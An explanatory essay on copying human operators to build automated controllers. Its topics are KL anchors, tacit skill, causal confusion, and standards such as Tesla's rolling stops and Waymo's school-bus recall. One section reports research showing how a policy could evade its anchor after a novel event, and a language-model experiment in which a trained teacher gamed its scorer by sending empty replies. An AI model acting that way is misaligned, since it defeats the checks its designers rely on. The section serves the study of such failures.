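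The claim that 30 minutes is enough also needs a qualification, because self-play took its roads, starting positions and destinations from as many as 50,000 recorded scenes, or 125 hours of traffic. Each simulated driver was heading for the place where a real driver's recording ended. This variety mattered more than the anchor. In the 200 difficult scenes, self-play without an anchor had an at-fault rate of 46% after training on ten recorded scenes and 4.9% after training on 50,000. With ten scenes, adding the 30-minute anchor reduced the rate only to 35%. The researchers treat these details as background data that is easy to obtain, but a designer of air traffic or power-grid controllers would still need a source for them.

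### When the anchor is unsure

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, that an anchor is only a prediction of what people would do. In an unfamiliar situation there is too little evidence to rule much out, so a sensible predictor will give some probability to actions that no operator would take.

In the earlier example, the anchor made the direct climb 1% of the time. Suppose that figure reflects the anchor's uncertainty in unusual traffic, and that real air traffic controllers would never make the climb. A policy that matched the anchor exactly would incur no penalty, although its divergence from real practice, KL(policy‖operators), would be infinite. With λ = 0.2, the reward could then raise the probability of the direct climb to 60%. The penalty is the same whether the anchor's 1% reflects what operators do or uncertainty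 about what they do.

The paper proves a general version of this for an idealised predictor. This predictor considers every computer program that might describe how the people behave, and gives more weight to shorter programs. The proof works roughly as follows:

1. Take any program that fits the recordings so far, and choose a simple event that has never happened.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until the event happens, and afterwards does whatever earns the most reward.
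3. The recordings cannot distinguish the two programs. The second is longer by some number of bits, n, so the predictor must give it at least 1/2ⁿ of the weight it gives the first.
4. A policy that waits for the event and then pursues reward alone therefore departs from the predictor by no more than about n bits in total.

If n were 20, the predictor would have to give the second program about a millionth of the weight of the first. Even that small a weight matters, because the policy incurs the resulting penalty only once, however long it then operates. More recordings help very little, because new kinds of simple event keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

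They looked for the same effect in a language model called Mixtral, which predicts text. One copy played a student. A second played a teacher and learned by reinforcement learning, earning more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded to an automatic scorer. The original model was the anchor. The researchers first tried the usual fixed price for departures, but the teacher ignored it once it had found a lucrative strategy. They then gave the teacher a strict limit on its total departure during a conversation, set at 10 or 20 nats. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. Ten nats are enough to switch completely to something the anchor would do about once in 22,000 conversations.)

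The teacher learned to send empty replies, which led the student to do the same, and the scorer rated this silence as neutral and gave it half marks. Starting this pattern used up most of the limit, but continuing it used very little, since an empty reply is easy to predict after several others. With the larger limit, silence took up an even greater share of longer conversations. Another language model compared the transcripts and preferred the original teacher to the trained one 85% of the time with the smaller limit and 89% with the larger.

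Silence is a much less serious failure than a collision. The experiment also covered only a few training runs and tested only part of the theory. The theorem concerns a predictor that no computer can run, and it proves that there is a way round the anchor that incurs little penalty, but not that ordinary training will find it. The objection also matters only where the reward is wrong. If the reward correctly scores a new emergency, the controller's freedom to depart from the anchor could save lives. But designers add an anchor largely because they don't trust the reward, and both are least tested in unfamiliar emergencies. The driving results don't settle the matter, because the test scenes came from the same collection as the training scenes.

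Cohen and colleagues suggest a more cautious anchor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of the operators assigns to it. Suppose three models put the probability of turning left at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and of turning right at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. The anchor gives 0.2 to left and 0.3 to right, and the remaining 0.5 is the probability of asking a person for help. If one of the models is correct, the anchor never overstates the probability that an operator would take an action, so the penalty KL(policy‖anchor) is at least as strict as a penalty based on the operators themselves.

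Nobody can compute the ideal version, and the researchers are reluctant to endorse a handful of neural networks as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic. They prove that requests for help become rare in the long run, but the anchor requests help when its models disagree, which is most likely in an unfamiliar situation. A power grid operator may have several minutes to reply, but a driver halfway across a junction may have less than two seconds.

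## Can unspoken skill be captured?

An anchor policy or a clone can pass on only the operator skill that its recordings contain, and people disagree about how much that is. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who popularized the idea of tacit knowledge, remarked in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. His remark is about speech, so it doesn't settle whether people's actions reveal the skills they can't put into words.

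Optimists think recordings can capture unspoken skill. Bratko and Šuc, in *Using Machine Learning to Understand Operator's Skill*, write that operators often cannot completely describe their skills "but can demonstrate" them, and they try to extract subconscious sub-goals from recordings. Sceptics reply that a log contains actions but not the reasons for them, as was true of the early flight logs. Both may be right about different parts of the same job. A log may perfectly record the timing of a movement that an operator cannot explain, but omit the reason they closed a valve, which they could give in one sentence.

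### Control without explanation

People can learn to hold a complex system at a target without being able to describe freely how to make the decisions, as Dienes and Berry (1997) put it in a review of research on learning. Much of the evidence comes from a simulated sugar factory. The participant chooses how many workers to employ each turn and tries to keep output at 9,000 tons. If W is the workforce in hundreds and P is the output in thousands of tons, then

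P(now) = 2W − P(before),

with both numbers kept between 1 and 12. On about two-thirds of turns, the program also moves the output up or down by 1,000 tons at random. Participants never see the equation, and the minus sign makes it hard to guess. Starting from 6,000 tons and ignoring the random changes, 800 workers produce 10,000 tons, and on the next turn the same 800 workers produce 6,000 again.

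*On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) reports three experiments in which people controlled simulated systems and then answered written questions about how the systems behaved. Practice improved their control but not their answers, while verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. People who were better at control also tended to give worse answers. Some psychologists took this as a sign of two kinds of learning that interfere with each other, one deliberate and reportable, the other neither. If they were right, interviews would work worst with the most skilled operators.

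Dianne Berry later helped to test a less dramatic explanation for why people who controlled the factory well were worse at answering questions about it. *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) points out that good controllers keep output near the 9,000-ton target, so they see little of how the factory behaves at other levels. The questions covered the whole range, typically giving the current output and a new workforce and asking what the output would be next. Poor controllers had strayed further from the target and so had met more of the situations in the questions.

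The researchers had 38 students run the factory for two blocks of 30 turns and then answer 12 questions. In each block, the students met an average of about 20 of the 144 possible combinations of output and workforce. They correctly answered 56% of the questions about combinations they had met and 39% of the others. In the second block, students who had met more combinations were on target less often (a correlation of −0.40), but they later answered more questions correctly (0.37).

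This supports the explanation, but the effect it was meant to explain barely appeared. The correlation between students' scores for control and for answers was only −0.10, which could easily be chance. It strengthened to −0.73 when the researchers set aside ten students who had done either well or badly at both, but a statistical program had picked those ten using the same two scores. The original finding was not very solid either. Nine of Berry and Broadbent's ten correlations were negative, and the ten averaged −0.31, but only one was significant by itself.

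In a second experiment, Buchner and colleagues gave some students a new target in every block, so that they would see more of the factory and answer more questions correctly. These students met more combinations than the others (an average of 39.5, compared with 31.1) but answered fewer questions correctly (8.2 out of 24, compared with 9.7). The researchers suggest that the students had met too many combinations to remember. Experiencing more situations therefore does not necessarily give people more knowledge that they can report.

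The sugar factory is also a poor model of professional skill. The students in the first experiment were on target for about 9 of the last 30 turns. When the researchers simulated someone who employed 900 workers every turn regardless of output, the average was 10.3. A person who knew the equation would choose a workforce halfway between the last output and the target (750 for an output of 6,000 tons, rounded to 700 or 800) and would be on target about 25 times in 30. The skill can therefore be stated in one sentence, and most of the students had not acquired it after 60 turns. These experiments show that beginners can improve at a task without being able to answer questions about it, but they provide little evidence about an operator with twenty years' experience who has trained other people.

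The explanation about missing experience does apply to real operators, though. A competent operator keeps the plant near its normal state, so their memory may have the same gaps as the recordings, and an interview may not fill them.

### Tips from records and tips from players

A much larger experiment tested whether a computer could give better advice about a job than people who had done it. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, built a game in which the player manages a kitchen and has to serve four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Workers must chop, cook and plate each burger, in that order. The chef is quick at chopping and cooking but slow at plating, the server is the opposite, and the sous-chef is average at everything. The player can sometimes finish sooner by leaving a worker idle until a more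 suitable task comes up.

The researchers first recorded 355 people recruited online as they played without advice. About half played three rounds with a full staff, and the others played two with a full staff and four without the chef. Afterwards, each person chose the most useful tip for future players from a list of 13 or 14. The most popular choice became the "human" tip.

A program produced a rival tip from the same recordings. The researchers could compute the best strategy for the game, and from that the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s and playing perfectly afterwards. For each candidate tip, the program went through the recorded games, replaced the player's action with the tip's action wherever the tip applied, and added up Q. It chose the tip with the highest average total. This calculation assumes that following the tip does not much change the situations a player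 meets. Covariate shift breaks the same assumption in behavioural cloning. Bastani and colleagues report that the situations did not change substantially in practice.

They then randomly assigned 2,328 new players to receive the program's tip, the human tip, a simpler program's tip, or no tip. They did not tell players where the tips came from.

| | Full staff | No chef |
|---|---|---|
| Human tip | "Strategically leave some workers idle" | "Server should cook once" |
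| Program's tip | "Chef shouldn't plate" | "Server should cook twice" |
| Average steps in the last round with the program's tip | 22.5 | 37.1 |
| Fewest possible steps | 20 | 34 |
| Perfect last round, program's tip | 35% | 19% |
| Perfect last round, other groups | 24–29% | Under 1% |

Players given the program's tip finished faster than those given the human tip in both kitchens. If the groups were equal in size, the reported statistics imply a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations with a full staff and 0.22 without the chef. Compared with players given no tip, the differences were about 0.34 and 0.39, respectively. These effects on average speed are fairly small, but the difference in perfect rounds without the chef is striking.

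The advice came from the computed strategy, not from good practice in the recordings that players could not put into words. The program used the recordings only to find where players fell short of that strategy. An earlier working paper on the project, *Learning Best Practices*, even used recordings from only the worst-performing quarter of players. Without the chef, hardly anyone played perfectly unless they had the program's tip. "Server should cook twice" was therefore a discovery about the game, and players had very little unspoken knowledge of it to report.

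The full kitchen is better evidence for the sceptics' view of interviews. Some people did learn the skill there, since 24% of players without a tip reached perfect play by the last round. Yet the earlier players, including the best performers, chose a vague piece of advice over a specific and more useful one on the same list. They had played only three rounds, however, and operators who have taught their job for years may choose better.

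The program's tips also show that a correct statement can convey little by itself. "Sous-chef should plate twice", from the simpler program, is part of the best strategy without the chef, but players who received it did worse than players with no tip. They didn't work out the rest of the strategy that makes it useful. In a follow-up with 1,496 people, paying players to obey "Server should cook twice" raised the proportion who still obeyed it in the last round by 18 percentage points but saved only 0.4 steps. But players who had this tip from the start tended to discover other parts of the best strategy after trying it for a few rounds.

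Nobody can compute the best strategy for safety-critical work, so *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the study, suggests estimating a good one from the records of the best workers. The researchers did not try this. Doing so would directly test the optimists' claim, because the advice could then come only from what skilled people had done.

### When the log leaves out the reason

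Suppose an operator sets a valve to 60% when a pump runs smoothly and to 20% when it rattles. The log records the pressure, the flow and the valve setting, but not the sound. If the pump rattles half the time and everything else looks the same, a clone trained to minimise squared error chooses the setting x that minimises

½(x − 20)² + ½(x − 60)².

The average squared error is lowest at a setting of 40%, where it is 400, compared with 800 at either of the settings the operator used. The operator never chose 40%, and it may be wrong for both a healthy pump and a failing one. Training on more recordings of the same kind would still give 40%.

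One remedy is a multi-modal policy, which assigns a probability to each possible setting instead of producing a single average. Trained on the same log, it learns to choose 20% half the time and 60% half the time. Each is a setting the operator would use, but the policy still can't match the setting to the situation. If the pump rattles only one time in ten, the policy chooses 60% nine times in ten. It agrees with the operator 82% of the time overall, but only 10% of the time when the pump is rattling, which is when the setting matters most.

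Richer sensing addresses the cause of the problem by recording cues the log would otherwise miss. With a microphone on the pump, the log contains the difference between the two cases, and an ordinary clone could learn to respond to it. But someone has to know that sound matters before fitting the microphone, and the sound cannot be added to ten years of old logs. Other cues are harder to measure. An air traffic controller may leave more room around an aircraft because the pilot sounded unsure when reading back a clearance. If the log stored only the words, the extra room would look arbitrary.

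If a log shows an operator doing two very different things in situations that look identical, the reason may be missing from the log. The difference may also be only personal habit. The pilots who trained the early flight clones, for example, held altitude in different ways, and a log that mixed their flights together would show the same kind of split.

### When an effect looks like a cause

Adding instruments can make a clone worse. A standard example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. If a recording of 1,000 moments includes five brakings of 20 moments each, the rule "brake if the light was on a moment ago" is wrong only at the start and end of each braking, so it matches the driver's action on 990 moments. But a car that follows this rule and sets off with the light out will never brake.

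Researchers call this causal confusion, because the clone treats an effect of the driver's decision as its cause. Waymo's network made the same mistake at stop signs. Testing on held-out recordings will not reveal the problem, since the light predicts braking just as well there. Industrial logs contain many similar signals. An acknowledged alarm or a running backup pump indicates that the operator has already noticed a fault, and a clone may learn to wait for that signal before it responds.

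Designers can hide the misleading signal, as Waymo did with the car's past movement. But a controller may also need that information, since a car's recent movement shows its speed and so how soon it must brake. Designers also have to spot the signal first, which is easy with a dashboard light but much harder with several hundred interdependent plant measurements.

Alternatively, an expert can correct the clone in a simulator, as in DAgger. The first time the car fails to brake for a stop sign, the expert's correction gives the clone an example of braking with the light off. A few hundred such examples could separate the cause from the effect, even if nobody notices the light. But the clone has to make the mistake before anyone can correct it, and the simulator has to include situations that lead to it.

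Asking the expert questions during training does not help with the pump unless the expert can hear it. An operator who sees a logged situation on a screen lacks the same information as the clone, and may give an average answer or assume the pump is healthy because it usually is. A simulator built from the log has the same defect, and an expert who answers confidently in it may hide that information is missing.

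### What operators can usefully be asked

Operators can often say what they pay attention to, even if they cannot say exactly what they do about it. One way to find out is to take an operator through a particular difficult shift, instead of asking about the job in general. The interviewer asks what they noticed at each point and what would have made them act differently. If the operator answers that "the pump sounded wrong", an engineer can work out where to put a microphone. The answer does not include the valve setting a programmer needs, but recordings can then supply it.

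Recordings capture timing well but are bad at showing which cues matter, which people have at least some chance of reporting. This division between recordings and reports fits the failure to program cranes from their operators' descriptions, since much of the operators' skill was probably in the timing.

People can also be mistaken about their own reasons, particularly when they recall an incident months later and know how it ended. Engineers can check a claim about a cue by recording the cue. If the operator did respond to the sound, the two groups of valve settings will separate once the log includes it. If the settings still overlap, either the operator's account was wrong or there is another cue nobody mentioned. An interview about past incidents also can't cover an emergency that has never happened.

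Another approach asks for knowledge about the plant instead of the skill. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe a method by Stirling, called CHURPS, in which an expert gives each control a number between 0 and 1 for how directly it influences each quantity in the plant. A program uses these numbers to plan what to do when some quantities are off target:

1. Take the most important quantity that is off target.
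2. If the error is large, try the control with the most influence over it. If the error is small, try a weaker control first, preferably one with few side effects.
3. Add any other quantities that this control will disturb to the list, and repeat until the list is empty.

Stirling ran this program for every combination of zero, small and large errors, and for cases where some controls had failed. A learning program then compressed the resulting plans into decision trees. The trees choose which control to use, and a conventional controller calculates how far to move it. The method controlled a simulated steel-rolling mill and the flight simulator that the early clones had flown.

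Unlike a log or an interview about past incidents, the trees can cover failures that never occurred on any operator's shift. But nobody observed an operator handling those failures. The plans follow from the expert's numbers and Stirling's planning rules, so they could leave out precautions that an experienced operator would take. Bain and Sammut also note that skilled people act from experience rather than working through influences in this way. The method therefore builds a controller from what an expert can state, and its success doesn't show that it captured unspoken skill.

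### Judging without knowing who acted

Most of the evidence so far comes from students, online game players and simple simulators. A direct test would use working operators and situations too rare for the usual habits to determine the response. Researchers could base these situations on past incidents and exclude them from all the recordings, interviews and rules used to build the controllers.

Experienced operators and three automated controllers would handle the same situations in a simulator. The first controller would be a clone trained on logs alone, the second a clone whose log also included the cues that operators named in interviews, and the third would be built only from what operators had said. Other experts would then grade replays of all the runs without knowing who or what had acted. The replays would need to hide obvious clues, such as a human voice on the radio, because air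 traffic controllers sometimes reject even their own past solutions when they believe a machine produced them.

If the clone trained on logs alone did as well as the operators, the optimists would be right about that job. If it did worse, but adding the cues from interviews closed the gap, the log had left out something that people could put into words. If the clone still fell short with those cues, the cause could be too few recordings or a skill that neither speech nor recordings had captured. Repeating the test with more recordings would help to tell these apart, because more examples should shrink a gap caused by too few recordings but would not remove one caused by an uncaptured skill.

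The experiment would have to be large. If the judges accepted 90% of the operators' runs and 80% of a clone's, researchers would need about 200 runs of each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would have to construct about 200 distinct rare situations, and minor variations on ten incidents would not be enough. The simulator would also have to reproduce everything the operators rely on at work, including the noise of the pump. Without those cues, the operators would be as badly informed as the clone, and the clone could match them without having learned their skill.

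## Is what operators do the right standard?

Even a log that captured everything an operator knew would record their bad habits. Designers who want a controller to work like human operators must decide which operators they mean. They could aim for the average operator, the best ones, or an ideal operator who is always careful and never tired.

The average can be a low standard. Imagine that 95 drivers in every 100 crash at the same typical rate, while the other five often drive drunk or exhausted and crash ten times as often. The average rate is then

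0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45

times the typical one. A self-driving car that crashed 20% less often than average would still crash 16% more often than most of the drivers around it.

A company can record the best operators once it has decided who they are, but the ideal operator is imaginary, so somebody has to write down how that person would behave. Lawyers and engineers have both tried to do this for driving.

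### How practice drifts

The main argument against copying current practice is that practice tends to become riskier over time. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, blamed steady pressure from managers trying to cut costs and workers trying to save effort. People keep the changes that seem to work, and these gradually move the work towards a boundary beyond which accidents happen, though usually nobody knows where that boundary is until someone crosses it.

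*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned this account into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift. The simulation shows that the mechanism is coherent, but not how often real workplaces drift this way.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" to describe what happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, killing seven people. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets, and the design did not allow for such damage. The shuttles returned safely, and engineers and managers came to see the damage as an acceptable risk.

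Experience doesn't reliably correct the habit of taking a risky shortcut. If a shortcut causes an accident once in 10,000 uses, an operator who takes it 200 times a year for ten years has an 82% chance of never having an accident because of it. The shortcut then looks like skill to that operator, and a controller trained to imitate the operator will copy it. Software can also repeat the shortcut far more often than one person can. If 3,000 cars each took it once a day, they would have an accident about every three days.

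### When the procedure is wrong

Rasmussen's work also supports using operators' practice as the standard. According to Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a summary of his paper, he held that people never follow rules to the letter, and that much "human error" appears only because investigators judge the work against the official description of the job. Investigators who look for broken rules after an accident will find some, but they might have found just as many on a day when nothing went wrong.

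The safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker distinguish how people imagine or write down work from how they do it. People who write procedures can't foresee every situation, so the people on the spot have to fill the gaps. Employees who want to disrupt a business without striking sometimes "work to rule", doing exactly what the procedures say and no more.

Departing from a procedure can also prevent harm. When US Airways Flight 1549 lost both engines to birds in 2009, the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, almost immediately started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, although the checklist put that step much later. Starting it early helped keep the aircraft's electrical systems and flight-control protections working, and all 155 people on board survived the landing on the Hudson River.

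This example supports trusting experienced people more than it supports copying their routine. Sullenberger's decision was not in the checklist, and it would not have been in recordings of ordinary flights either. A log also doesn't label a departure from procedure as a shortcut or a rescue. In both cases it shows the operator doing something else and nothing bad happening afterward.

### Rolling stops

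Driving is a good test of these arguments, because the written rules are short and people break them in plain view. In October 2020, Tesla gave some users of its "Full Self-Driving (Beta)" software a feature called "rolling stop", which let the car pass a stop sign without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists the conditions:

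- The driver had turned the feature on.
- Every road into the junction had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 miles per hour.
- It had a clear enough view, and detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

Tesla's list of conditions was an attempt to define when a rolling stop was safe. If any condition failed, the car came to a full stop. Many drivers do something similar. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a San Francisco resident says she makes rolling stops herself, but only when it's safe.

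After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla decided to disable the rolling-stop feature and recalled 53,822 vehicles. The recall report states that entering a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision, although Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries from it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said there were "no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). But the recall report doesn't give the number of rolling stops the cars had made, so the absence of known collisions over 15 months is weak evidence. A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles, and incomplete stops were again among the examples given (Fortune, 2023).

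Tesla's engineers had written this habit down as explicit conditions. If a controller had learned it by imitating recorded drivers, an inspector would have had to watch the car drive to find it.

### Assertive driving and school buses

Waymo's cars used to be known for driving too politely. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management there, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive", which he called necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco. He said overly passive cars become disruptive. In one of his examples, a delivery truck is blocking the lane, and a Waymo will now cross the double yellow line to get round it, as a human driver would.

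Ludwick's account is good evidence of what Waymo intended, but the evidence about how the cars behave is more mixed. Police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo in September 2025 after watching it make an illegal U-turn. Most of the other reports come from passengers and passers-by, and one report of a rolling stop is secondhand. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully.

The school-bus problem is better documented. Texas, like other US states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted by Waymo, explains that the company had also designed its cars to avoid holding up buses. Software released on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then drove on because their software determined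 that they were in the bus's way.

Each rule was sensible, but the car prioritized the wrong one. Waymo changed the software so that the car no longer put the bus's progress ahead of staying still, and had installed the change in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the problem.

The assertive driving and the school-bus violations both became public in late 2025, but the recall report attributes the violations to the change in prediction and doesn't mention assertiveness.

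The remedy did not end the violations. By late January 2026, the Austin school district had recorded 23, some after the update (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the work was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026), which does not necessarily contradict NHTSA's finding.

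One of the later incidents shows how much the choice of standard matters, because a Waymo was fairly cautious compared with the other traffic but still broke the law. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a bus picking up children in Austin on 12 January. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. The car's system sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals, the worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

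In a statement quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its cars did better than people around school buses. He also said that human drivers in Austin had been passing school buses illegally more than 10,000 times a year. Waymo's cars had done so about two dozen times. But these totals mean little unless we know how often each group encountered a stopped school bus. If Waymos made up one in 400 of those encounters, two dozen violations would be roughly in line with the human rate. The two counts also cover different periods. Waymo's own safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, so it evidently did not think the human rate excused the problem.

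### The careful driver in law

British law holds self-driving vehicles to a higher standard than average human driving. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles under which these vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The law already judges people's driving by this benchmark, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

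The UK government published ten draft safety principles for automated vehicles in June 2026 and consulted on them until 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The principles draw on five areas of good driving: control of the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. In June the UK's official list of automated vehicles was still empty, as Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) note.

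A court can apply the "careful and competent" test to each incident after hearing what happened, but an engineer needs to know in advance what the test requires. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) defines "careful" as noticing risks in good time and "competent" as handling the car well, particularly in critical situations. It also treats too much care as a fault, because an overcautious car is less useful as transport.

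There is also a choice of what to measure. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) observes that a comparison with a careful and competent driver could use crashes, broken rules or effects on traffic flow. Tesla's rolling stop might do well on crashes and traffic flow while breaking the rules every time. Proposed United Nations guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the standard, without presuming that any one approach is better. That would leave much of the decision to the companies whose cars are being assessed.

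### The careful driver in numbers

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, covers systems that take over driving in a motorway lane and includes two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the models are meant to separate accidents that an automated car should prevent from those it can't be expected to prevent. The car should avoid any collision that the model driver would have avoided.

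*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) describes how the first model responds when a car in the next lane cuts in. The model ignores the other car until that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Its deceleration builds over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 metres per second squared. It brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away at the cars' current speeds.

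Take a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) and another that cuts in at a steady 20. The gap between them closes at 10 metres per second, and the model driver uses it up as follows:

1. Perceiving and reacting takes 1.15 seconds, which uses 11.5 metres.
2. While the braking builds up, the closing speed falls to about 7.7 metres per second, and the gap shrinks by another 5.5 metres.
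3. Full braking removes the rest of the closing speed in 7.7² / (2 × 7.6) ≈ 3.9 metres.

The total is about 21 metres. If the gap is smaller than that when the other car leaves the centre of its lane, the model driver crashes, and the collision counts as unpreventable. A driver who braked equally hard but started half a second sooner would need only 16 metres. At gaps between 16 and 21 metres, an automated car's crash would therefore count as unpreventable even though this quicker driver would have avoided it.

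#### Comparing the models with real drivers

Half a second is a realistic difference. Olleja and colleagues took 38 near-crashes from a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers on their usual journeys. In each one, another car cut in and the driver braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the movements of both vehicles, removed the driver's braking, and let each model take over.

The second model uses fuzzy logic, like the controllers that Mamdani built from operators' rules. It predicts where both cars are heading and brakes gently or hard depending on the threat.

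| Result in 38 near-crashes | First model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later and avoided a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake (no crash) | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

The first model crashed in three cases where human drivers had not. Each time, the other car moved across quickly, but the model takes the same time to react however urgent the situation is. The fuzzy model braked more than two seconds before the human driver in five events, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model is neither competent nor careful, and that the fuzzy model may be too careful.

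The choice of events favours the human drivers, because a near-crash is by definition a crash that somebody avoided. The researchers also left out distracted drivers and those who avoided a crash by steering. Still, two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and a model of a competent driver ought to avoid the crashes they avoided. The timing results are harder to interpret, because in 14 of the events there would have been no collision even if the driver had done nothing, so a model that braked later than the driver was not necessarily wrong.

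A car that only matches the first model could crash where an ordinary driver wouldn't, while one that copied the fuzzy model might brake whenever a neighbouring car drifted slightly within its own lane, and surprise the driver behind. Olleja and colleagues want regulators to test such models on both crashes and near-crashes, and to make the modelled driver's response depend on urgency.

#### An attentive driver who doesn't slow down

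They also recommend considering Waymo's NIEON model, short for "Non-Impaired road user with their Eyes ON the conflict". It represents a driver who is sober and looking in the right place. This driver expects other people to behave normally and responds as it becomes clear that they aren't.

Waymo used an attentive-driver model to defend its record after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. According to Blad, the child ran out from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14, based on its "peer-reviewed model."

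The comparison is about reactions, and it seems to assume the human driver was going as fast as the car. A careful driver might have been going more slowly before the child appeared, because other children and a crossing guard were nearby and a parked car blocked the view. NHTSA's investigation includes how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time. Ensured separation also depends on this kind of planning ahead, which a reference driver defined by reaction time leaves out.

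### Choosing whom to copy

Developers who want to copy best practice don't need a complete model of the ideal driver, because they can select from recordings of real ones. In behavioural cloning, this means giving each recorded action a weight w and minimising

Σ w · (−log π(a | o)).

A weight of 0 removes an example, and a larger weight gives it more influence on the clone. The hard part is setting the weights.

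Choosing the people with the best records can reward luck. If 100 equally good drivers each average one episode of hard braking a month, about 37 will have none in any given month. A company that kept only those 37 would not be selecting better drivers.

Discarding recordings that ended badly doesn't help much. If a shortcut causes one accident in 10,000 uses, discarding the accident would remove one example of the shortcut and keep the other 9,999.

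Developers could instead discard every recording in which the driver broke a rule. This would remove the rolling stops, but also the recordings of drivers who sensibly crossed the line to get round a delivery truck. If people make most of their rolling stops at empty junctions, it would also leave few examples of empty junctions, and the clone would have to extrapolate there. It would be better to keep those recordings and replace each rolling stop with a full stop, much as an expert corrects a clone's choices in DAgger. Developers would then need to adjust the rest of each recording, since a car that had stopped would reach the far side of the junction later.

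At present, the developers usually make this choice, as Agarwal and colleagues did with their excavator drivers and Cornelisse and colleagues did with their half-hour of Waymo data. Trades that train and examine their own people could instead ask instructors to mark the recordings as they would mark a trainee.

Several instructors should mark the same recordings separately to find out whether they share a standard. High agreement can be misleading when most of the work is acceptable. Two instructors who each passed 90% of recordings at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so 85% agreement would be little better than chance.

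To find out whether the selection was right, developers could train one controller on all the recordings and another on the selected ones, then test both in new situations, including near-crashes. They must score the controllers on something other than the rule used for the selection. If they selected drivers who made full stops, counting full stops would show only that the training worked. Collisions, near-collisions and delays to other traffic would be more informative, if the simulated drivers nearby can react.

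Working operators could look at each situation in which the two controllers act differently and explain why people usually do what the selected data left out. The selection has removed a skill if they can point to a hazard that the usual practice avoids, and has probably removed a shortcut if the only benefit they can name is saving time or effort.

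## How air traffic controllers judge machines that work as they do

Operators also decide whether a new automated controller gets used. According to Westin's *Strategic Conformance* (2017), several attempts to introduce tools that suggest how to resolve conflicts between aircraft have failed because air traffic controllers would not accept the advice. For instance, a program might always choose the shortest safe route when a person would rather put the two aircraft on diverging courses.

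Strategic conformance is the apparent match between a machine's way of solving a problem and the operator's own. If it makes people more willing to take a machine's advice, that would be a reason to build human practice into the machine even where another method works equally well.

### Their own solutions in disguise

To test properly how controllers judge machines that work as they do, researchers needed a machine that solved problems exactly as a particular person would, and nobody knew how to build one. In the MUFASA project, Westin, Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst used recordings of the person instead.

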